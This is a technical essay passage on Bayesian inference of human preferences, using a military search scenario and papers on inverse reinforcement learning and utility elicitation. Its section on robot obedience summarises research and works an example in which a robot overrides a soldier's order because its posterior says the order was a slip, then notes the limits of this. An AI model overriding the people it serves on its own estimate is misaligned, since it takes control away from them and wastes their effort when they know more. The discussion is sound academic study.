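Economists have the same difficulty when they divide one coefficient by another to find what people would pay for something like a shorter journey. *Assuring finite moments for willingness to pay in random coefficients models* (Daly, Hess and Train, 2012) gives a test for it. Let *x* be the coefficient in the denominator, which in the search task is the time weight, and let *f*(*x*) be its density on the positive numbers. The average of 1/*x*ᵏ is finite if and only if *f*(*x*)/*x*ʰ has a finite limit at zero for some *h* greater than *k* − 1.

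A uniform density that reaches zero does not give a finite mean, and neither does a normal distribution, even one cut off at zero. A triangular density that falls steadily to zero, which León and Miguel assumed for their travellers' coefficients, gives a finite mean but an infinite variance. Beta(8, 2) behaves the same way near a time weight of zero, so the rate has a mean of 8 but an infinite variance.

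Simulation can hide the problem. Daly, Hess and Train simulated the value of an hour of travel time with different distributions for the cost coefficient, using ten runs of ten million draws for each. With a uniform distribution, the simulated mean averaged £60 an hour, with a standard deviation of £14 between runs, although the true mean is infinite. With a normal distribution, it averaged £1.88, with a standard deviation of £6.57. Censoring the most extreme 1% of the normal draws produced a stable mean of £7.24, but the stability was a result of the censoring. The variance also depended on the censoring, falling from 1,955 to 171 as the censored share rose from 1% to 10%. The medians were stable throughout, at £6.00 for the uniform distribution and £5.60 for the normal.

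Daly and colleagues suggest several remedies. One is to keep the denominator away from zero, but the result then depends on the bound. With a uniform posterior, capping the health weight at 0.99 gives a mean rate of 3.7, and capping it at 0.999 gives 5.9. Another is to allow only a limited number of types of people, none with a cost coefficient of zero. The simplest is probably to put the distribution on the ratio itself, which *Heterogeneity distributions of willingness-to-pay in choice models* also examines. In the search task, the observer would give the trade-off rate a prior with a finite mean, such as a lognormal, and the posterior mean would then stay finite after any series of choices. For many purposes, though, the median rate is enough.

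### Choosing between the mean and the mode

Ramachandran and Amir used the posterior mean as their estimate of the reward function. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim (2011) argued for the mode instead, also called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. The mean, they said, averages over all reward functions, including many that conflict with the person's behaviour, so the best plan under the mean reward function may conflict with that behaviour too.

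They illustrated this with five positions in a row. One action usually moves the person right, and the other always returns them to the left end. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so it is best to try to move right from every position. The observer sees the person try to move right at all five positions and has to infer the two end rewards. Under the posterior mean, the best plan is to use the returning action at the leftmost position, whereas under the mode it is to do what the person did at every position.

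Choi and Kim's example favours the mode because its normal priors peak at the true rewards. They also limited the rewards to between 0 and 1, which shifted the prior means away from the true values, to about 0.47 at the left end and 0.54 at the right. However, the mode also gave the right plan with a uniform prior, while the mean gave the wrong action in two positions.

They also compared the two estimates in larger tests, with mixed results. They used gridworlds of two sizes and tried two numbers of unknown weights in each. When both methods used the prior that had generated the weights, the mode gave better plans in all four cases and was slightly closer to the true weights. With a uniform prior, the mode gave better plans in three of the four cases, but the mean was closer to the true weights in all four. In a simplified car race, an expert who liked speed reached the goal in about 20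 steps, while the plan based on the mode took 25 and the one based on the mean took 33. Some of these differences may come from the sampler, which converged much more slowly than the search for the mode.

The objection about conflicting behaviour is weaker than it looks, because a person who makes mistakes doesn't always follow the best plan. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also proves that the best plan for the posterior mean has the smallest expected shortfall over the posterior, because a plan's value is linear in the rewards.

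The mode remains useful because a program can find it by following the slope of the posterior uphill, without sampling. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) still uses it, though it notes that approximating the full posterior would be feasible. Other papers have sampled the posterior but kept only its mean, including *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), which suggests that future work could use the full distribution to plan more cautiously or to decide what to ask the person.

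### Personalised models

A more recent comparison is *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which personalises generative models. The researchers started with a library of models, each trained to do well on one measure of quality, such as brevity or factual accuracy. Taking a weighted average of the models' parameters produces a merged model, and the weights determine which qualities it favours. To find the weights for a user, the researchers showed the user pairs of outputs, recorded which one the user preferred, and applied Bayes' rule with a logistic choice model. They then used the posterior mean as the weights.

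Language models simulated most of the users, each working from a written description of that user's tastes. After 100 choices, these simulated users preferred the personalised model to an equal-weight merge in 92% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77% for image captions and 64% for stories. These figures exclude ties and comparisons where the verdict changed with the order of the two outputs. Counting each of these as half a win lowers the figure for radiology summaries to 77%.

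The mean was not clearly better than the mode. On summaries, users preferred the model built from the mode in 71% of decided comparisons after 100 choices, but the two were about even after 500. The mean won about 58% of the time on captions, and the two were nearly even on stories. Weights fitted by maximum likelihood, which ignores the prior, beat the mean in all three tasks.

The posterior mean gave steadier weights than maximum likelihood. For summaries, Shen and colleagues compared the weights inferred from different samples of 25 choices by adding up the absolute differences. The total averaged 0.11 for the mean and 1.00 for maximum likelihood. But steady weights can be too close to the prior, and a small squared error in the weights doesn't guarantee a better merged model. In a separate check on captions, a single model from the library scored higher than the merged model on the inferred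 reward in 125 of 126 cases. Using the weights directly as merge coefficients is therefore convenient but not generally the best rule.

The prior's density grows without limit as any weight approaches zero, so there is no highest point on the ordinary scale. Shen and colleagues therefore defined the mode on a transformed scale, and a different transformation could have given a different mode.

They also examined whether the remaining uncertainty predicted the results. To measure it, they divided the average standard deviation of the posterior by that of the prior, so a value of 1 means that the choices haven't narrowed the distribution on average. Users with lower values tended to be more satisfied with their models, but the relationship was weak for stories. Conclusions are hard to draw from only six or seven users per task. Some users may have had tastes that the available measures captured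 well, which could both narrow the posterior and improve the merged model.

In simulations that matched the assumed prior and choice model, nominal 90% posterior credible intervals for the weights divided by the choice model's temperature, which acts as the inverse of κ, contained the true values about 89% of the time after 10 or 25 choices. But intervals from the prior alone contained them just as often and were slightly narrower. When the fitted prior was too concentrated around equal weights, coverage for the weights themselves fell to between 71% and 77%.

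### What to report beside the mean

A mean of 0.80 could come from Beta(8, 2) or from the much narrower Beta(80, 20). At a building with *p* = 0.5, where the threshold is 0.67, the probability that waiting suits the soldier better is 86% under Beta(8, 2) and more than 99% under Beta(80, 20). An observer should therefore report an interval with the mean, and state whether the interval leaves equal probability above and below it or is the shortest that contains the stated probability.

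The posterior's shape matters too, because an interval doesn't show where the probability lies inside it. A small plot is usually enough to show a long tail, a pile-up at 0 or 1, or two separate peaks with the mean between them. Plotting the prior as well can help readers see how much the choices have changed it.

For a particular decision, the most useful number to add is the probability that the weight is above the threshold. With Beta(8, 2), this is 94% at *p* = 0.7, 65% at *p* = 0.3 and 46% at *p* = 0.2. These probabilities are the same whether the observer works with weights or trade-off rates. For example, the chance that the weight is above 0.77 is also the chance that the rate is above 3.3.

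## When the posterior mean is enough to choose well

An agent that only has to choose an action can often discard the posterior and keep its mean. The argument for this has five premises:

1. The reward is a weighted sum of losses, so it is linear in the weights.
2. The weights affect how good the outcomes are, but not what happens.
3. The agent will learn nothing more about the weights before it chooses.
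4. All the candidate weights are on a common scale.
5. The agent should choose the action with the highest expected reward.

If all five hold, the action that is best on average over the posterior is also the best action for a person whose weight equals the posterior mean, so the plug-in calculation gives the right choice however wide the posterior is.

### One building

For a person with health weight *w*, waiting is better than entering by

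*w*(*C* + *pH*) − *C*

The costs *C* and *H* and the probability *p* are the same for every candidate weight. Averaging over a posterior with mean *m* therefore gives

*m*(*C* + *pH*) − *C*

which is the advantage of waiting for a person whose weight is exactly *m*.

The mean reflects both how probable each weight is and how much is at stake under it. Suppose a soldier's weight is 0.8 with probability 60% and 0.3 with probability 40%, so the mean is 0.6. With the simulated costs, the advantage of waiting at *p* = 0.6 is 16*w* − 10. Waiting gains 2.8 units if the weight is 0.8 and loses 5.2 if it is 0.3, an average loss of 0.4. The agent should therefore recommend entering, although waiting probably suits the soldier better. Using the mean weight gives the same loss, but using the median or the mode, which are both 0.8, would lead the agent to recommend waiting.

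### A whole mission

The same argument works for a plan that covers many decisions. Suppose a mission has 20 buildings with *p* = 0.3 and 20 with *p* = 0.7, and the soldier's weight is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9.

| Plan | Expected health loss | Time loss | Reward if *w* = 0.5 | Reward if *w* = 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 0 | 400 | −200 | −40 | −120 |
| Wait only at *p* = 0.7 | 60 | 200 | −130 | −74 | −102 |
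| Never wait | 200 | 0 | −100 | −180 | −140 |

The average rewards equal those for a person with a weight of 0.7. The best plan on average is to wait only at the more dangerous buildings, which isn't the best plan for either candidate weight. So a plan based on the mean can be a sensible compromise and still look odd to someone who expects it to be the best plan for one of those weights.

Ramachandran and Amir proved the general result in 2007. In their setting, an agent moves between states, and each state *s* has an unknown reward *R*(*s*). Fix a plan, and let *N*(*s*) be the expected number of visits to state *s* under that plan, with later visits discounted. The value of the plan is

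*V* = Σ *N*(*s*) *R*(*s*)

where the sum runs over all the states. The visit numbers depend on the plan and the environment, but not on the rewards. Averaging over the posterior therefore replaces each *R*(*s*) with its mean and leaves the rest unchanged. Since this is true of every plan, the plan with the highest average value is the best plan for the mean rewards.

The visit numbers come from the equation for the value of a fixed plan. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. In matrix form, this is **V** = **R** + γ**TV**, where **T** contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the plan. Solving for **V** gives **V** = (**I** − γ**T**)⁻¹**R**, where **I** is the identity matrix. Each row of the inverse matrix holds the visit numbers for one starting state.

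A plan's shortfall from a starting state is how far its value there falls below that of the best plan for the true rewards. Ramachandran and Amir also make the stronger claim that planning with the mean minimises the expected combined shortfall across starting states, for a whole family of ways of combining them. This is true if we add the shortfalls, but it can fail if we take the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose the soldier could start at a building with *p* = 0.45 or one with *p* = 0.40, and the weight is again equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. The best plan under the mean weight is to wait at the first building and enter the second, which gives an average combined shortfall of 2.7. Waiting at both gives an average of 2.0, because all the errors happen under the same weight. The exception doesn't affect an agent that maximises expected reward, as premise 5 requires.

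### Obeying an order or following the estimate

A person may also give an order that conflicts with the agent's estimate of what they want. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gives a robot orders that it may or may not follow. The person and the robot share a reward function, but only the person knows its weights. The robot infers the weights from the orders, which are sometimes wrong, with a probability given by a logistic rule.

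The main results assume that each round is independent of the last. Under this assumption, the best robot takes the action that is best for the posterior mean, by the linearity argument. On average it does at least as well as a robot that always obeys, since it could also choose to always obey.

The best robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. In that case, every weight that remains possible after an order makes that order the best action, so the average of those weights does too.

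Suppose the armoured robot takes orders from the soldier but can override them. The soldier orders it to come along at three buildings with *p* = 0.7, then orders it to stay behind at a fourth with the same report. If the weights 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 start out equally likely and κ is 1, the posterior mean after all four orders is 0.70. Sending the robot is then better by 1.9 units, so the last order was probably a slip and the robot should go anyway.

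That conclusion depends on the robot knowing everything about the building that the soldier knows. A soldier who has just watched the gunman leave has a good reason for the order, and a robot that treats the order as a mistake will waste the soldier's time. Milli and colleagues' robot sees the full state of the world and has to learn only the person's weights, but robots outside a simulation rarely know that much.

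As the robot learns, it gets closer to obeying only those orders that are the best action. The robot has more to gain by disobeying a person who makes more mistakes, but it also takes longer to learn that person's weights. Milli and colleagues also found this pattern in simulations with ten actions and ten features.

If the robot's reward function leaves out something the person cares about, the robot can mistake good orders for bad ones. In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less often than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more often than they would have with the right model, but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

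They also suggest a way for a robot to detect missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period, and for each order it finds the weights that make that order most probable. Some set of weights usually makes a single order the best action, so the robot should almost always agree with the order. If it often doesn't, its list of features is probably wrong and it should keep obeying. A trial of ten orders improved the results of robots with missing features and didn't harm the others. But this check can't work in the search task. A weight near 1 explains any order to wait, and a weight near 0 explains any order to enter, so no single order could reveal a missing feature.

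If a robot uses the posterior mean, a wrong rationality coefficient κ also changes what it does. Milli and colleagues prove that the maximum likelihood estimate doesn't have this problem. When the weights can take any size, a wrong κ multiplies all the estimated weights by the same factor, so the best action stays the same.

The proof doesn't apply to the search task, because the weights there have to sum to 1 and so can't offset the error. In the earlier example, guessing κ too low gave a health weight of 0.81, while guessing it too high gave 0.64 for the same soldier. At *p* = 0.4 the threshold is 0.71, so an agent using the first estimate would recommend waiting and one using the second would recommend entering.

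### Harms that don't add up

In the search task, every injury counts as 10 units, however many the soldier has already had. That would be wrong if the third injury were fatal.

A reward function can add up separate losses if preferences between gambles depend only on the probability of each loss taken by itself, a condition called additive independence. In one gamble on a coin toss, heads means an injury at each of three buildings and tails means none. In another, heads means an injury at the first building only, and tails means injuries at the other two. Each building carries a 50% chance of injury in both gambles, so a reward function that adds injuries gives them the same score. But if suffering all three injuries would be fatal, nearly everyone would prefer the second gamble, because it never causes more than two.

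But the argument for the mean requires only that the reward be linear in the unknown weights, so the harm from an injury can depend on how many came before it. Suppose we know that the first two injuries each reduce health by 10 units and the third reduces it by 1,000. The reward is still −*w* × (health loss) − (1 − *w*) × (time loss), and only the formula for health loss changes. An agent with a posterior mean of 0.7 can still treat it as the true weight, as long as it keeps count of the injuries. At the last building of a mission, with *p* = 0.05, the threshold is 0.95 for an unhurt soldier and 0.17 for one with two injuries, so the agent should recommend that the first enter and the second wait.

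An agent that doesn't keep count will also misread the soldier's choices. If an error-free soldier with two injuries waits at *p* = 0.05, the agent will infer a weight above 0.95, when the choice shows only that the weight is above 0.17.

People may also differ in how much they fear death compared with injury. A single health weight can't represent this, but adding a separate feature for death can. The reward is then linear in three weights, for injury, death and delay, so the agent can still use their posterior means. The weight on death will be hard to learn, though. Few missions will reach a point where death is likely, so its mean will depend mostly on the prior.

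Plugging in the posterior mean fails if an unknown quantity enters the formula nonlinearly. Suppose the health loss from *n* injuries is 10*nᵃ*, and the exponent *a* is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The loss from three injuries is then either 30 or 270 units, an average of 150. Using the mean exponent of 2 gives 90, which is 60 units too low.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis give another example of rewards that can't simply be added together. Someone collects gold coins in a maze with traps, and their utility is the logarithm of the number of coins if they get out and zero if they don't. No fixed reward per coin represents this, since the second coin adds about seven times as much utility as the eleventh. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis use the example only to show that their own assumption, a discounted sum of rewards, is one of many possible.

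The linearity argument still applies if we average the rewards instead of the quantities in a formula. In the injury example, this means treating the loss from one injury, the loss from two, and so on as separate unknowns and using the mean of each. Adding features can always make the reward linear like this, because any reward function can be written as a sum with one term for each possible outcome.

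The agent then has more unknowns to infer. In the video-game version, where 23 of the 40 buildings held threats, a mission could end with 0 to 23 injuries. If each injury hurts more or less than the last, the agent needs up to 23 numbers for the health losses. It may need another 40 for the delays if each wait also matters more or less than the one before. If a delay is worse for somebody who is already hurt, the agent needs 432 numbers, one for every combination of injuries and delays. It could learn very little about most of them from a person's choices.

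It therefore matters which losses we can score separately. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus, 2013) surveys conditions that allow this and proves that an undirected graph can always represent conditional additive independence exactly, with separation in the graph showing which attributes are independent. For the search task, the important question is whether the graph should link injuries and delays. Without the link, the agent needs 63 numbers instead of 432.

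### A change of scale can reverse the advice

Premise 4 is easy to overlook because the scale of the weights doesn't affect the choices of a single error-free person, though it does affect an average over several possible people.

Suppose a soldier's health weight is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, and the drone reports *p* = 0.3. If the weights sum to 1, the mean health weight is 0.7 and entering is better by 0.9 units. If the time weight is instead fixed at 1, the health weights become the trade-off rates, 1 and 9, and their mean is 5. Waiting then loses 10 units and entering loses 0.3 × 10 × 5 = 15, so waiting is better by 5. The advice reverses even though the evidence is the same and each candidate weight still leads to the same choice as before.

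| Convention | Advantage of waiting if *w* = 0.5 | Advantage of waiting if *w* = 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights sum to 1 | −3.5 | 1.7 | −0.9 |
| Time weight is 1 | −7.0 | 17.0 | 5.0 |
| Health weight is 1 | −7.0 | 1.9 | −2.6 |

Setting the time weight to 1 doubles the first candidate's rewards and multiplies those of the second, cautious candidate by 10. The cautious candidate's influence on the average, relative to the first's, is therefore five times what it was before.

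Even when each candidate's health and time weights sum to 1, the option that is better on average can depend on the units. If we count the delay as 1 unit of time instead of 10, the same two candidates have health weights of 0.09 and 0.47, and waiting becomes better on average, by 0.13 units. The advice from Bhat and colleagues' agent could depend on the units in this way.

The convention matters less when the posterior is narrower. With a posterior of Beta(8, 2), the agent should recommend waiting whenever *p* is above 0.25 if the weights sum to 1, above 0.125 if the time weight is 1, and above 0.29 if the health weight is 1. With Beta(80, 20), which has the same mean but is much narrower, the three cut-offs are nearly equal, at 0.250, 0.238 and 0.253.

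With a uniform posterior, the recommendation depends absurdly on which weight is fixed at 1. Fixing the time weight makes the mean health weight infinite, so the agent recommends waiting unless the building is certain to be empty. Fixing the health weight instead makes the mean time weight infinite, so the agent always recommends entering.

### What justifies the average

Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, examines this problem for utility functions in general. An agent that doesn't know someone's utility function can put a probability distribution over the possible functions. It then averages over both what might happen and what the person's utilities might be, hence the name "expected expected utility". Work on games with incomplete information and on preference elicitation uses such averages. Boutilier points out that the resulting decisions depend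 on how one represents each utility function, and uses the basic axioms of decision theory to look for conditions under which the averaging is sensible.

If someone's preferences between gambles satisfy the axioms, a utility function represents those preferences, but they determine it only up to an added constant and a positive multiplier. The constant doesn't affect the choice between waiting and entering, because adding 100 to all of one candidate's rewards raises both averages equally. The multiplier changes how much a candidate influences the averages, and the candidate's preferences don't determine it.

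Economists face a similar problem when they add up the utilities of different people. Our hypotheses are about one person, and only one of them is true, but we still have to say whether a given loss would matter more to this soldier under one hypothesis than under the other.

Chajewska and Koller reply that we can treat a person's utility like any other unknown fact about them, such as their blood pressure. This is a good reason to put probabilities on utilities, but blood pressure comes with a unit, and we have to give utilities one before we can average them.

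We can supply the unit by choosing a loss and assuming that it is equally bad under every candidate. Each convention in the table does this implicitly. If we fix the time weight, we assume that a delay is equally bad under every candidate, and if we fix the health weight, we assume the same about an injury. If we make the weights sum to 1, we assume it about one unit of health loss and one unit of time loss combined. Changing the units changes this combination, which is why it can reverse the advice.

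On this view, choosing a convention means making an assumption about people, which we may have reasons for. For example, if we think soldiers mind delay about equally and differ mainly in how much they mind injury, we should fix the time weight. The soldier's choices between waiting and entering can't test this assumption. Asking how much money the soldier would pay to avoid each loss doesn't settle it either, because we would then have to assume that money matters equally under every candidate.

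The choice model offers another possible unit. If κ is the same for everyone, larger rewards lead to fewer mistakes, so an observer could infer the scale from how reliably a person chooses. Milli and colleagues' simulations draw each person's weights at random and use one rationality parameter for everybody, so a person with larger weights gives more reliable orders. But outside a simulation, reliability is a poor measure of how much something matters, because a tired soldier makes more mistakes without caring less about being shot.

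An agent could also avoid scales by recommending whichever action is more likely to be better, but this ignores the sizes of the possible gain and loss. If the soldier's weight has a 60% chance of being 0.8 and a 40% chance of being 0.3, the agent would recommend waiting, even though the possible loss is nearly twice the possible gain on the sum-to-1 scale.

The simplest safeguard is to repeat the calculation on different scales. If every plausible weight is on the same side of the threshold, no change of scale can reverse the advice. If the weights fall on both sides but all the reasonable scales give the same advice, it is probably safe. If the scales disagree, the posterior alone can't justify a recommendation, and the agent needs either more evidence about the person or a reason to prefer one scale.

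### When choosing isn't the whole task

The other three premises are reasonable for an agent that makes one choice on someone's behalf, but they fail in some of its other tasks. Premise 2 fails when the agent has to predict what the soldier will do, because how the soldier weighs health against time then affects what happens as well as how good the outcome is.

Premise 3 fails when the agent can ask a question before it chooses. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier treats deciding what to ask as a sequential decision problem, in which the agent balances the time and effort of asking against the quality of the final decision.

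Premise 5 fails when the agent must avoid a serious error about the weight, even if this lowers the average reward. Two posteriors with the same mean can give very different probabilities of such an error.

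## Why predictions and questions need the whole posterior

The posterior mean is a poor substitute for the whole posterior when an agent must predict what a person will do, judge whether its advice suited them, or decide whether to ask them something first. These tasks depend on how widely the plausible weights are spread and whether they fall on both sides of a threshold.

### Predicting a person's choices

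The predictive probability of an action is its probability under each candidate weight, averaged over the posterior:

P(wait) = Σ P(wait | *w*) P(*w*)

Suppose a soldier's health weight *w* is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, and the drone reports *p* = 0.9. Waiting is better by 19*w* − 10. With κ = 1 and no advice, a soldier at 0.3 waits 1% of the time and a soldier at 0.9 waits 99.9% of the time, so the predictive probability of waiting is 0.51. A plug-in calculation uses the mean weight, 0.6, and gives 0.80. That would be right for a soldier who mildly prefers waiting, but this soldier has a strong preference one way or the other.

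The error is larger for a series of choices. If the soldier searches ten such buildings, the chance of ten waits in a row is 0.50, because a soldier at 0.9 almost always waits and a soldier at 0.3 almost never does. The plug-in probability is 0.80¹⁰, or 0.11. The chance of ten entries in a row is 0.44, but the plug-in probability is about 1 in 11 million. A planner using the plug-in prediction would expect about eight waits and set aside 80 units of time, but the soldier would probably need either almost no time or 100 units.

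Averaging over the posterior at each building separately doesn't solve this, because 0.51 to the tenth power is 0.001, even further from 0.50. One person's choices share one weight, so we have to average the probability of the whole series, as in a mixed logit model. If the soldier's weight changed at random from building to building, 0.001 would be correct. A few repeated choices would show whether the weight is fixed or changing, since after one wait a soldier with a fixed weight waits again 99% of the time.

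The example is extreme because its posterior has two peaks. Unadvised choices and refusals can't produce two peaks if κ is known and the prior is uniform. Under the logistic rule, the logarithm of each choice's probability is concave in the weight, and the sum of these logarithms is also concave, so the posterior has only one peak. Two peaks can come from the prior, for example if some earlier soldiers were very cautious and others were in a great hurry.

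The plug-in error is usually smaller when the posterior has one peak. For a Beta(8, 2) posterior and a building with *p* = 0.5, the plug-in probability of waiting is 88% and the predictive probability is 79%. Trust also reduces the error. If the soldier with two possible weights follows advice 80% of the time regardless of the weight, the predictive probability of accepting a recommendation to wait at *p* = 0.9 is 90%, and the plug-in probability is 96%.

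In *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2023) average over the posterior to predict what a person will do while clearing a workspace with a robot. The robot is given the task's goal but has to learn which objects the person prefers to handle. But its planning formula averages the person's likely actions and the likely rewards separately. This ignores the connection between them, since someone who picks up the fragile objects probably prefers to handle them.

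### Judging whether advice succeeded

Bhat and colleagues judge advice by whether the other action would have given the person more reward. Suppose the agent recommends waiting and there is a threat inside. Waiting costs (1 − *w*)*C* and entering would have cost *wH*, so the advice succeeded if

*w* ≥ *C* / (*C* + *H*)

With equal losses, this threshold is 0.5. Advice to enter the same building would have succeeded only for a weight of 0.5 or less. If the building turns out to be empty, the weight hardly matters, because advice to enter succeeds for everyone and advice to wait fails for everyone with a weight below 1.

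When the posterior mean is near 0.5, the agent may be very unsure whether its advice succeeded. Suppose the weight is equally likely to be 0.40 or 0.62, and the soldier meets a threat after advice to wait. The mean is 0.51, so a plug-in calculation records a success, although the probability of success is only 50%. At a mean of exactly 0.5, the two losses are equal and a tie counts as a success, so the calculation would record a success for either recommendation.

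The verdict then affects the predicted trust. In the earlier trust example, a success raised trust from 0.50 to 0.58 and a failure lowered it to 0.33. With those figures, the plug-in prediction here is 0.58, whereas the average over the posterior is 0.46.

In the experiments, participants' trust reports soon correct such a prediction. But the agent also uses these reports to estimate how strongly each person reacts to successes and failures. If it records a failure as a success, its estimates must account for a fall in trust after apparently good advice. Bhat and colleagues update the weight from the choice alone, but it would be better to use the trust report as evidence about the weight too, because a fall in trust after this building suggests a weight of 0.40. This could be especially helpful when the person accepted the advice, since acceptance reveals little about the weight.

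Their adaptive agent uses the posterior mean to plan recommendations, predict behaviour and judge whether its advice succeeded. The linearity argument justifies using the mean only for choosing an action. The mean can give wrong predictions, because the probability of waiting follows a curve, and wrong judgements of success, because the verdict changes abruptly at the threshold. These errors can also affect the recommendations, because the agent plans ahead using its predictions of how trust will change.

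### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing. Suppose the posterior over the weight *w* is uniform from 0 to 1 and the drone reports *p* = 0.7. Waiting is better by 17*w* − 10, which averages −1.5, so an agent that has to choose now should recommend entering. But there is a 41% chance that *w* is above the threshold of 0.59, in which case the soldier would be better off waiting.

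If the agent could learn the weight first, it would still recommend entering below the threshold, and gain nothing. Above the threshold it would recommend waiting, and gain 17*w* − 10. The average gain is

∫ (17*w* − 10) d*w*, from 10/17 to 1, = 49/34 ≈ 1.44

A plug-in calculation assigns no value to the same information. It treats the weight as known to be 0.5, so no answer could change its recommendation.

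Asking takes time, which also costs the soldier something. The time weight averages 0.5 here, so a delay of *x* units has an average cost of 0.5*x*. Learning the weight is therefore worth up to about 2.9 units of delay, compared with the 10 units it takes to wait for the armoured robot. It is worth more if the agent can use the answer at later buildings too. (These values average over the candidate weights, so like the recommendations in the previous section, they can change with the normalisation.)

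A wide posterior doesn't guarantee that more information is valuable. If the agent knows only that a soldier's weight is below 0.5, learning the exact weight is worth nothing in this task, because the best advice is to enter for any weight below 0.5.

### Two ways to choose a question

An agent usually can't learn the exact weight, so it has to choose between questions that would each give it only partial information. It can pick the question it expects to improve its next decision the most, or the one it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most.

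The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ P(*w*) log₂ P(*w*), in bits. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer. An error-free yes-or-no answer provides the most information, one bit, when "yes" and "no" are equally likely.

The two methods can give different results. Suppose the posterior is uniform and the agent can ask the soldier about one of three imaginary buildings. The table shows how much each question would improve the next decision at two real buildings if the soldier answers without error.

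| Would you wait if the threat probability were... | Information gain | Improvement at *p* = 0.3 | Improvement at *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (is *w* above 0.5?) | 1.00 bit | 0 | 1.38 |
| 0.7 (is *w* above 0.59?) | 0.98 bits | 0.13 | 1.44 |
| 0.3 (is *w* above 0.77?) | 0.78 bits | 0.35 | 1.16 |

At a building with *p* = 0.3, the most informative question can't change the agent's recommendation to enter, because even a yes from the soldier raises the mean weight only to 0.75, below the threshold of 0.77. The least informative question is the most useful there because it is directly about the decision the agent has to make.

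Boutilier's general reason to focus on the decision is that people's feelings about impossible outcomes are irrelevant to it, and even relevant information may improve it only slightly. But information gain has the practical advantage that an agent can calculate it without knowing which decisions will come later.

### Questions about prenatal tests

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, chose questions by how much the answers were expected to improve the decision. Their program advised pregnant women on whether to have a test for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome. Both tests raised the risk of miscarriage, but the riskier one was more accurate and could be done earlier. In their model, the best choice depended strongly on how a woman felt about miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome, whereas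 common practice was to recommend testing to all women over 35.

The model had 108 possible outcomes, and a full interview about all of them would have been exhausting. The program started from a prior based on other women's utilities and repeated these steps:

1. Find the best strategy for the mean utilities.
2. Estimate the expected loss from recommending it, compared with the best strategy for the woman's actual utilities.
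3. Stop if the expected loss is small enough.
4. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest value of information and update the distribution.

The program therefore used the mean to choose a strategy, but the whole distribution to decide what to ask and when to stop.

Each question asked the woman to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble that gave the best possible outcome with probability *s* and the worst otherwise. Chajewska and colleagues proved that, if the utilities are independent of each other, her answer at the most valuable *s* always separates utilities for which different strategies are best. The threshold has the same role in the search task, so the best question in the table is always the one about a building with the same *p*.

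They used four fifths of the recorded utilities of 51 women to build the prior and the rest to test the program. They ran the test separately for each maternal age and with two stopping rules. Losses are on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best.

| Stopping rule | Average questions | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2.3 to 3.9 | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Stricter | 5.9 to 9.0 | 0.001 to 0.015 | 0.087 |

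The averages are low for a model with 108 outcomes, but the looser rule worked badly for at least one woman. The program usually overestimated its loss, so it tended to ask too many questions. Most questions were also fairly easy. The first was on average 0.41 from the point where the woman would have found the two options equally good, and answers are most reliable far from that point.

The test had data from only fifty-one women, too few to estimate how utilities for different outcomes vary together, so the program treated those utilities as independent. Chajewska and colleagues point out that a mixture of several bell curves could represent groups of people with very different utilities, but they had too little data to fit a mixture. The test also used the same women's utilities for every age. Finally, the program looked only one question ahead, so it could reject a question that was useful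 only in combination with the next.

### Questions for a robot arm

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, taught a robot arm how to carry objects. A person demonstrating the task may keep a coffee cup away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it gets to people, so the demonstrations give a misleading weight for distance from people. The robot shows the person pairs of movements and asks which is better, choosing each pair by expected information gain.

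The standard method starts from the posterior after the demonstrations, including its errors. Merker and colleagues changed this posterior before asking any questions. They kept the weights learned well from the demonstrations, flattened the distribution over the neglected weights, and moved the weights on irrelevant features close to zero. The most informative questions were then mainly about the neglected aims.

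The comparison used simulations of two tasks and scored each method by the reward of the movements that the robot rated highest. Across 20 combinations of tasks and neglected aims, the new starting distribution improved on the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions in one combination.

The simulations also suggest that a summary of the posterior can leave out something useful even when it includes the spread. Merker and colleagues' method needed a bell curve to edit, so they replaced the original posterior with one that had the same mean and covariance. This change alone made the results worse than the standard method's, though the edits more than made up for the loss.

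They then ran a study with 12 people, who answered ten questions per task. The new starting distribution improved the learned rewards, as did telling participants which neglected aim to focus on, and combining the two had a larger effect than their separate effects would suggest. The experimenters told participants what the robot was supposed to value, and told the program which aim was neglected. The study therefore didn't test how well the method learns people's own preferences or detects neglected aims by itself.

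Focusing attention on one aim can also hide the trade-off. In simulations where one aim was neglected, the explanations helped at first, but the results later got worse because the robot learned little about how to balance that aim against the others. One participant didn't know how much priority to give the named aim. In the search task, asking the soldier to think only about health would be useless, since anyone who ignores the delay will choose to wait.

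An agent can also learn by choosing actions that lead people to reveal more. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding a bonus for information gain to the robot's reward. The bonus switched off once the leading hypotheses predicted the same action. With simulated people who made no errors, the bonus lowered reward in the first of six rounds. With people who made errors, it lowered reward in the first two rounds, and later rewards were about the same as without it or slightly higher. In this task, the robot seems to have learned nearly as much just by working with the person.

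### Letting the person decide

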